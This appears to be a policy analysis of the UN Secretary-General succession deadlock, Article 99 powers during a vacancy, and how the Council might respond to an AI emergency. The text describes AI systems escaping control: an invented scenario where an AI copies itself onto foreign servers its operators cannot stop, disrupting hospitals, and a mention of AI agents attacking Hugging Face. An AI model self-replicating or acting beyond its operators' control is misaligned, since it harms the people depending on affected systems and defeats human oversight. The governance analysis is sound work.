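| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but faces two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto, down from three in the poll of 20 November. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told the Associated Press that a vacuum at the top of the UN "becomes more credible with each passing day".

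The Council still has time to agree on a candidate. It recommended Waldheim on 21 December 1971, ten days before he took over. But Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said after the tenth poll that the Council might need contingency plans, according to IANS's *UN may need contingency plan if Security Council deadlock on next Secretary-General* (2026). If the deadlock lasts into January, five newly elected members will replace five current ones, but the governments with vetoes will stay the same.

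### Who could sign the letter on 1 January

The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* points out that the Charter has no provision for a vacancy and that no Secretary-General has yet finished a term without a successor. Whether anyone could use Article 99 during a vacancy would depend on how the person in charge came to hold that role.

| Person in charge | Whose agreement it takes | Nearest precedent | Could that person use Article 99? |
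|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres, with a short extension | Council, subject to veto, and Assembly | Thant, 1966 | Yes |
| An Acting Secretary-General whom the Council recommends | Council, subject to veto, and Assembly | Thant, 1961 | Almost certainly |
| Someone the Assembly installs alone | Assembly | Lie, 1950 | Arguably, but a permanent member could dispute it |
| The deputy or another official, without an appointment | Nobody's | Cordier, 1961 | Almost certainly not |

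A short extension of Guterres's term would be the simplest course. In 1966 the Council and the Assembly kept U Thant in office for almost two extra months while they settled his second term. But Al Majalla's *Deadlock in UN succession battle could leave a vacuum* reports, citing confidential documents, that the United States does not want Guterres to stay on even temporarily. If that is right, an American veto could rule out an extension.

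An Acting Secretary-General would need the same two approvals. The Assembly gave Thant that title on 3 November 1961, on the Council's recommendation, for the rest of the late Dag Hammarskjöld's term. An acting appointee could probably invoke Article 99, although it mentions only "the Secretary-General". Thant had gone through the full procedure of Article 97, and the acting title did not stop him from handling the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a month before he received a regular appointment. He did not invoke Article 99 while acting, so his tenure does not settle the point, but the Council could hardly claim that someone it had recommended to run the office lacked one of the office's powers.

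The law is much less clear if the Assembly acts alone. In 1950, after a Soviet veto blocked Lie's reappointment, the Assembly voted 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to extend his term by three years. His supporters argued that this was not a new appointment, because the Assembly was only amending its own 1946 decision to give the first Secretary-General a five-year term. The Soviet Union called the extension illegal and refused to recognise Lie as Secretary-General once his original term ran out.

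That argument would be harder to make for Guterres. The Council's 1946 recommendation of Lie set no term, but its recommendations since 1976 have generally specified start and end dates. Extending Guterres's term without a new Council recommendation would therefore contradict the Council's decision as well as change the Assembly's.

In 1950 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, advised that the General Assembly could not admit a new member state without a recommendation from the Security Council. The Charter uses the same phrase, "upon the recommendation of the Security Council", for admitting states and for appointing a Secretary-General. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary General of the United Nations* (2025) cites the opinion in concluding that the Assembly may not appoint a Secretary-General by itself.

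Sara Bertotti, an analyst at Security Council Report, accepts the parallel for an ordinary appointment. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Can the General Assembly appoint an Acting Secretary-General* (2026), however, she argues that the court's reasoning may not apply to a temporary head appointed during a deadlock that outlasts the term. A difference in consequences supports her, because the UN can go on working without admitting a new state, but a post that the Charter requires stays empty if the Council does not recommend a Secretary-General. One objection is that a temporary appointment could become a way around the veto, and Lie's three-year extension was hardly temporary. An appointment of a few months, ending as soon as the Council made a recommendation, would be easier to defend.

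Even so, a permanent member that rejected the appointment would probably reject the first Article 99 letter as well. It could raise a point of order, arguing that the letter did not come from the Secretary-General and that Rule 3 therefore did not apply. The President of the Council would rule on the objection, and under Rule 30 the ruling would stand unless nine members voted to overturn it, so the outcome could depend on which country held the presidency that month.

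If nobody makes an appointment, an official would have to run the UN from day to day, and some diplomats expect this to be one of the under-secretaries-general. It could also be Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General. The Assembly resolution that created her post lets the deputy act for the Secretary-General, which assumes that someone holds that office. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) concludes that if she simply took over, any decision reserved to the Secretary-General, including the formal alert under Article 99, "would have no legal basis".

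Andrew Cordier's experience in 1961 supports the same conclusion. Cordier, an American who had been Hammarskjöld's executive assistant, looked after the UN for nearly seven weeks over Soviet objections. The UN force in the Congo was in the middle of a dangerous operation, but he could not authorise changes to its size, strategy or rules of engagement.

A mistaken use of Article 99 would do less legal damage than a mistaken order to troops, because the letter leads only to a meeting. A caretaker might therefore be tempted to send one to see what happened. But the Council's President would have no duty to act on it, and members could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about the sender's authority.

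### An AI emergency during the gap

Suppose that on 3 January engineers at an AI company told the UN that one of their systems was copying itself onto computers in several countries and that they could not stop it. The UN's technology office could still call members of the scientific panel to check the claim. But the head of the office would have no one to report to who could oblige the Council to meet by sending it a letter.

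This would make little difference if a Council member was willing to ask for a meeting. A caretaker could pass the evidence to that member and brief the Council if invited. If no government would raise the matter, a caretaker could call the company and its home government and ask for the facts, but could not credibly warn them that an Article 99 letter would follow if they refused to answer.

The caretaker's nationality could also cause trouble. The Soviet Union objected to an American caretaker while Washington and Moscow were on opposite sides in the Congo. A caretaker from the country whose company had lost control of the AI system, or from that country's main rival, would invite the same suspicion.

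The Global Observatory suggests that the Assembly could use its *Uniting for Peace* procedure to appoint a leader, on the grounds that a vacancy might itself threaten peace. An AI emergency would strengthen that claim. But the procedure allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures, which is very different from filling a post. If nine Council members were ready to call an emergency session of the Assembly, any one of them could already have asked for a Council meeting.

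Guterres keeps the full power until the end of December, and an item the Council added to its agenda because of a letter from him would stay there after he left. A successor chosen in the last days of the year would have the same power from 1 January, but might have no senior team and few contacts in the AI companies.

The Global Observatory recommends that the Assembly adopt procedures for future vacancies that give any interim appointee the full powers of the office. If the office is vacant in January, the appointing resolution would remove most of the doubt by stating that the Acting Secretary-General may exercise every function of the Secretary-General, including those under Article 99. The Council would have to accept the same wording in its recommendation, so any permanent member could veto it.

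## Would a Secretary-General use Article 99 over AI? Reasons and a worked example

Guterres has warned governments about AI since 2017, when he told the General Assembly that it could affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). ETV Bharat's *'We May Be The Last Generation Able To Set The Terms'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said people alive today may be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which they live with machines. He gave these warnings in speeches and has never put AI before the Council under Article 99.

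Article 99 leaves the decision to the Secretary-General, so the law does not explain this restraint. Sievers and Daws attribute the general caution of Secretaries-General to the "considerable political risk" that an invocation carries for them and for the Council.

The reasons for using Article 99 sparingly are each sometimes true, but some are much weaker in an AI emergency than in a war. The argument is that invoking the article has serious drawbacks for a Secretary-General and secures only a meeting, which the Council often holds anyway. The publicity also makes private persuasion harder, so a Secretary-General should save the article for the rare case in which nothing else will work.

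### What a letter costs and what it wins

A Secretary-General depends on the goodwill of governments to take calls, pay their contributions and let UN staff in. Sievers and Daws argue that invoking Article 99 uses up a great deal of this goodwill, partly because it is so rarely done. International Intrigue adds that invoking the article implies the Council has not been doing its job. After the Gaza letter, Israel's ambassador to the UN publicly accused Guterres of prolonging the war.

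A letter about a failing American AI system would anger a more powerful government. The Trump administration's funding cuts have already hit the UN hard, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. A Secretary-General who feared more cuts would be worried about food deliveries and clinics as well as a second term, and that concern for aid is a respectable reason to hesitate.

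But how much goodwill a Secretary-General would lose depends on what the letter asks for. A letter that described damage, accused nobody and asked governments to share information would give the developer's home state less to resent than the demand for a ceasefire in Gaza gave the United States. Secretaries-General also offend powerful governments without using the article. In September 2026 Guterres told reporters that powers that "themselves violate international law" sit on the Council and paralyse it, according to Outlook India. Those words probably lost him some goodwill too, and they did not oblige anyone to meet.

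A Secretary-General may also look ineffectual if the Council meets and does nothing. U Thant stayed silent over Biafra largely for this reason, and the veto of the Gaza ceasefire resolution shows that the risk is real. The risk is greatest when the letter asks only for something a single government can block. In an AI emergency, some of the most useful requests need no vote. The Secretary-General could ask every government to check its networks, preserve records and name an official whom others can call. Governments could start as soon as they read the letter. The Council also looks bad if it fails to act on a widely reported appeal, as Sievers and Daws point out.

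The objection that a letter would be redundant was fair over Gaza, where the Council had already met many times. It would also be fair against a letter about AI in general, which the Council has discussed repeatedly and on which the UN's own scientific panel has warned of "catastrophic harm". For a particular incident, the Secretary-General can test the objection by phoning a few Council members to ask whether any will request a meeting. If one will, the letter can usually wait. Security Council Report argues, however, that the power becomes more useful when the Council is so divided that members would struggle to agree to discuss a new crisis at all.

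### Double standards and quiet diplomacy

Critics asked why Guterres had invoked the article over Gaza but not Sudan. AI would raise a similar problem. OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and outside researchers also investigated the attack. A laboratory in a more secretive country might publish nothing. A Secretary-General who relied on public evidence could therefore write to the Council only about American companies, which would look biased and would punish the companies that disclosed the most.

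It would help if the Secretary-General announced, before any emergency, that he or she would consider a letter whenever an AI system was causing continuing harm in several countries, its operators could not stop it, and two independent sources had confirmed both facts. The same test would then apply to a company in California and a laboratory in Beijing. The Secretary-General could also use it to explain why he or she had chosen one case over others, which Guterres found hard to do over Sudan. The evidence would still be biased, and governments would argue over whether a case met the test.

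The worry that a public letter could hurt quiet diplomacy is more serious. Sievers and Daws say that publicity may give diplomatic efforts momentum or inhibit private ones. In an AI emergency, the company's engineers and its home government can do the most to help. After a public letter, the company's lawyers may tell the engineers to stop talking, and the government may start defending its reputation.

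Still, a Secretary-General can start privately and go public later, and some have taken steps in between. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Waldheim first asked the Council for closed consultations, and he later thanked it for having "immediately responded". His unpublished letter on Lebanon in 1976 produced no formal meeting. A private approach therefore needs a time limit, and in an AI emergency the limit should be hours, because silence after that mostly benefits whoever is hiding the facts.

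### The home states of the AI companies, and false alarms

An AI emergency would probably involve a permanent member of the Security Council directly, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. In most other crises the Secretary-General can hope to avoid this. According to Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any global mechanism to control AI, and that he meant to keep his country's lead and encourage the technology rather than restrain it. A letter about an American system would therefore reach a government that treats AI as a national asset, and China would probably be no more welcoming to a letter about a Chinese system.

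A Secretary-General therefore cannot count on a binding decision against the developer's home state. That weakens the case for a letter but does not defeat it. Over Gaza, the United States was protecting an ally's military campaign, but a government whose company cannot stop its own AI system has reasons to want it stopped, since that country's hospitals might be next. The government might accept help even if it vetoed an order.

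The risk of a false alarm is harder to answer. If a Secretary-General called the Council together over an AI system that turned out to be harmless, governments would discount the next warning, even one from a successor. A successful warning can also look like a mistaken one. If the letter led engineers in six countries to remove a dangerous system within a day, few people would be hurt, and critics would say there had never been a danger.

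This is the best reason for restraint, and it supports a high standard of evidence for a formal letter, but not silence once that evidence exists. Wrongly staying silent also damages trust, as the UN learned over Sri Lanka. The Secretary-General can limit the harm from an error by asking for modest, reversible steps and by correcting the record publicly if the facts change.

### What a letter could do that nothing else does

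Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to warn the Security Council before harm occurs. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) observes that the dangers of a new technology may become apparent only after wide deployment, when they are harder to contain. The Council has not made early warning about technology routine. In October 2024 it adopted its first statement specifically on technology and peace. Earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to reflect scientific advances in reports on the situations before the Council and mentioned the need to anticipate the effects of science, but members removed both passages. The Secretary-General therefore has no standing invitation to give the Council such early warnings, but does not need one to use Article 99.

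Past uses of Article 99 are a reason to keep expectations modest. Nearly every letter and speech in the record came after fighting had started, including Hammarskjöld's over the Congo. An Article 99 letter that reached the Council before an AI system had done serious damage would be close to unprecedented.

A formal letter also creates a public record, because the UN publishes it, and the developer's home state normally has to answer in front of the Council. Telephone calls and closed consultations leave little that a later investigation could use. Governments have agreed that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology, and a published letter would make it hard for the home state to claim that it had not known. The agreement is voluntary, though, and it fits hackers better than a system that no one is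 directing.

Countries without AI companies perhaps have the most to gain from the use of Article 99. Guterres said in July 2026 that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to Khaleej Times. In November he told the Council that commercial interests and rivalry between states were driving an "uncontrolled race", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The Stimson Center describes a related fear among developing countries that they will be left behind. If a small state's hospitals had failed, the Secretary-General could describe the harm on its behalf, so that it would not have to accuse a government it depended on.

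The pressure on the home state is the least certain benefit. The Gaza letter did not move the United States, but it challenged a settled policy. In the early days of an AI emergency, the home state may not have a policy and may be hoping that the company fixes the problem before anyone notices. A public letter would make the problem known, which could be enough to get the state to share what it knows.

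### Has anyone proposed it?

A limited search found no published proposal from a scholar, think tank, official or candidate for the office to use Article 99 over AI, though it could easily have missed one. In the General Assembly, the six candidates were asked about the article in general. The closest parallel is a call that PassBlue published in March 2020 for Guterres to invoke it over COVID-19.

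People who write about the Council and AI mostly want to improve its routine work. Security Council Report recommends an informal group of members' technology experts, which could be formed without a resolution and meet after a significant incident. It also wants members to make fuller use of existing procedures to raise cyber incidents when formal discussion proves difficult. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that AI incidents often involve neither. It suggests recurring briefings and a clearer account of how AI bears on finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. It considers a new committee or agenda item unrealistic for now because the permanent members do not agree.

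Others want to restrict the technology itself. The UN's human rights chief called for international limits on AI in September 2026 (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had called for a binding agreement on such limits before 2027 and an independent body to enforce it. Governments had not reached an agreement by September 2026. According to The Next Web, the argument for such limits once relied on extrapolation but now relies partly on reports of real incidents.

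These proposals are all for permanent arrangements, which may be why none of them uses Article 99, a power meant for a single event. People tend to think of it once something has gone wrong. In 2023 Brazil told the Council that it should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned against treating the whole subject as a security matter by concentrating discussion in the Council. An Article 99 letter would fit that view if it were about one dangerous incident rather than AI in general.

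A Secretary-General who weighed all this would probably use Article 99 over AI only if harm was visible in several countries, governments had confirmed it, and the Secretary-General had learned that no Council member would ask for a meeting. That combination would be rare, because some government would usually raise the matter first.

### A hypothetical emergency, day by day

In this invented case, a company in the territory of a permanent member (the "host state") runs an AI system that spreads to servers in several countries and disrupts hospitals and payments there. The Secretary-General, a woman, holds a regular appointment. Countries A and B are neighbours that distrust each other. Country C hosts a large UN aid operation.

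**Monday.** Hospitals in A lose access to patient records, and card payments fail in B. Each government assumes criminals are responsible. In C, a UN agency cannot pay its local suppliers and reports the failure to New York, where the Operations and Crisis Centre records it as an ordinary outage. The company's engineers discover that their system is running on servers the company does not control, and they fail to shut it down. The company tells the host state that evening, but nobody tells the UN about the system because no rule requires it.

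**Tuesday.** One of the engineers calls a member of the UN's scientific panel whom she knows from university. The panel member finds her account plausible and calls the UN's technology office, and the Secretary-General hears about it by noon. The Secretary-General has one frightened source and an outage in C that fits the engineer's account, which is enough to justify telephone calls but not a letter.

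She calls the company's chief executive, whose lawyer calls back to say the company is investigating. The host state's foreign minister acknowledges "a technical problem" and asks her to keep it quiet, because news of it could start a run on banks. The request is reasonable, and she agrees to say nothing until the next morning. She tells the minister and the company that she is considering a letter under Article 99.

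She then calls the prime minister of A and passes on the warning without naming the engineer. Officials in A contact their counterparts in B through the UN's directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. More than 120 countries had joined the directory by October 2025, according to Security Council Report. It connects governments, so she can encourage them to use it but cannot run the exchange herself.

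In the evening she asks three elected members of the Council whether they would request a meeting. One has a defence agreement with the host state, and the other two want proof first. An adviser suggests closed consultations, as Waldheim requested in 1980. She decides not to rely on these alone, because the host state would be in the room while governments outside the Council, whose networks might also be affected, would hear nothing. She tells the Council's President in confidence that she may send a letter.

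**Wednesday.** At 7 a.m. A's cybersecurity agency confirms that the company's system is on hospital servers. At 9 a.m. B's agency finds the same system in its payment network. B's defence minister suspects A attacked the payment network and does not believe the two cases are connected. He has put part of the army on alert. He has not publicly accused A, since governments usually want strong evidence before they openly blame another state for a cyberattack. At 10 a.m. the chief executive admits to the Secretary-General that the company cannot stop the system and does not know when it will be able to.

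A letter is now reasonable. Two governments have independently confirmed the facts, the operator has admitted that it can no longer intervene, and the harm is continuing. B's alert links the matter to international peace. Without the alert, she could still write on the ground that B's suspicion was foreseeable, but the host state could more easily call the matter purely technical. No Council member has asked for a meeting. She calls the host state's foreign minister to say that the letter will go out at eleven.

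### What the letter says

Hammarskjöld's letter of July 1960 is a good model because it was three sentences long. He saved the details for the meeting, where he could explain them and answer questions. A short letter is quick to draft and commits its author to few facts that might later prove wrong.

An AI letter needs a little more, because governments outside the Council must be able to act on it. It should also name Article 99, which Hammarskjöld did only in his speech, so that the President's duty to call a meeting is beyond doubt. It might read:

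> Under Article 99 of the Charter, I draw the Council's attention to an event that in my opinion may threaten international peace and security. An artificial intelligence system is operating on servers in at least three countries without its operator's authority. It is disrupting hospitals and payments. Two governments have confirmed its presence, and the operator has told me it cannot yet stop the system. I do not know how the event began, and I have seen no evidence that any state intended it. I request an urgent meeting to hear my report and suggest eight o'clock this evening. In the meantime, I ask all governments to check their networks, to share what they find and to take no action against one another over this event.

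The third country is C, where UN technicians found the system on the agency's own server after they learned what to look for.

The letter does not name the company or the host state. Affected governments need the company's name and already have it privately, and journalists will have it within hours. Leaving both names out of the letter gives the host state a last chance to come forward voluntarily. The Secretary-General can name the company in her report to the Council that evening.

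The letter also avoids the phrase "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects definitions that differ on important points. One requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Another, from a statement that experts signed in Shanghai, applies when a system operates outside anyone's control and poses catastrophic and existential risks. The host state could spend the first hour of the meeting arguing that the phrase did not apply because its company still had a plan, an argument it could not make about hospitals being unable to open their patients' records.

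### What the Council can do on Wednesday night

The President calls the meeting for eight o'clock. The host state may ask for it to be closed, and the Secretary-General can accept that because her letter is already public. The Council then has several tools, which differ in whose agreement they require.

| Tool | Agreement it takes | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Invite engineers, panel members and affected states to speak | Nine votes, no veto | Gets technical facts to every member at once |
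| Presidential statement | Every member | Calls for restraint between A and B and for shared information |
| Small committee to collect facts | Nine votes if members treat it as procedural, as they did over Laos in 1959 | Compares evidence from A, B, C and the company |
| Resolution recommending steps | Nine votes and no veto | Asks states to disconnect affected servers and report back |
| Binding order under Chapter VII | Nine votes and no veto, after a finding that a threat to the peace exists | Requires unwilling states to disconnect affected servers |

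The last tool has some basis in the Charter. Article 41 lets the Council order the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that writers have cited this language to support measures against digital networks. The Council has plenty of freedom to decide whether a threat exists, because this is more a political judgement than a legal one.

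Inviting the company is harder than the table suggests. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that international organisations are often poorly suited to direct participation by private companies and often strongly oppose it. But the Council had heard from three heads of AI companies in September 2026, so members could hardly call an invitation unthinkable, though the company could still decline.

### If the host state cooperates

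The host state's ambassador confirms the facts on Wednesday night and names the company. An engineer explains by video what the affected governments should do. The ambassador of B hears, in front of fourteen other governments, that A's hospitals have the same problem. B stands its troops down on Thursday, which may be the meeting's most valuable result and needs no vote.

By Thursday afternoon the members have agreed on a presidential statement that asks all governments to help the company's engineers and to avoid accusations while the work continues. The host state helps write the statement, so it has little reason to block it. On Friday, four more countries report that they searched their servers after reading the letter and found the system there.

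One of the four refuses to disconnect a data centre that earns it a lot of money. The host state, which has the strongest interest in ending the episode, may now want a binding order. A permanent member that objects to international control of AI would then be asking the Council to use its coercive powers, and its rival might demand something in return. If the threat of an order persuades the data centre's owners, the Council doesn't have to vote. When the Secretary-General reports again the following Wednesday, most hospitals are working, but nobody is sure how many copies remain.

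### If the host state denies the problem

The host state says on Wednesday night that the company has suffered an ordinary criminal attack and that its own agencies are dealing with it. It also says the Council has no business discussing a private firm. The company, which admitted the facts to the Secretary-General that morning, now refers all questions to its government. The host state objects to the agenda but cannot find six other members to vote no or abstain, because the Secretary-General's letter describes failing hospitals.

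The Secretary-General's report matters more in this case. She tells the Council what the chief executive said and when he said it. A and B, which the Council has invited to speak, present what their technicians found, and C's ambassador presents the UN agency's findings. B's government learns that its neighbour was also a victim, whatever the host state says about the cause. The Secretary-General must protect the engineer, so she uses only what governments and the company told her directly.

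On Thursday, France and two elected members propose a committee to collect evidence. They call this a procedural step, citing the Laos precedent. The host state argues that an investigation is a matter of substance and therefore subject to its veto. The Council has no agreed way to settle that argument quickly. The outcome would depend on how the President ruled and whether nine members supported the ruling. Even if the committee were created, a permanent member might refuse to cooperate with it.

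On Friday, a veto blocks a stronger resolution demanding that the company share its records. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but permanent members have seldom applied the rule to themselves, and the host state denies that there is a dispute. Nine Council members can then call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. The Assembly could meet on Saturday and recommend that every state disconnect the affected servers.

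Governments can still protect themselves after the veto. A, B and C can remove the system from machines on their own territory, although without the company's help they will work more slowly and may miss copies. Other countries have been able to search their networks since Wednesday morning. By Saturday, hospitals in the host state have begun to report problems, and reporters there are asking why their government told the Council that nothing was wrong.
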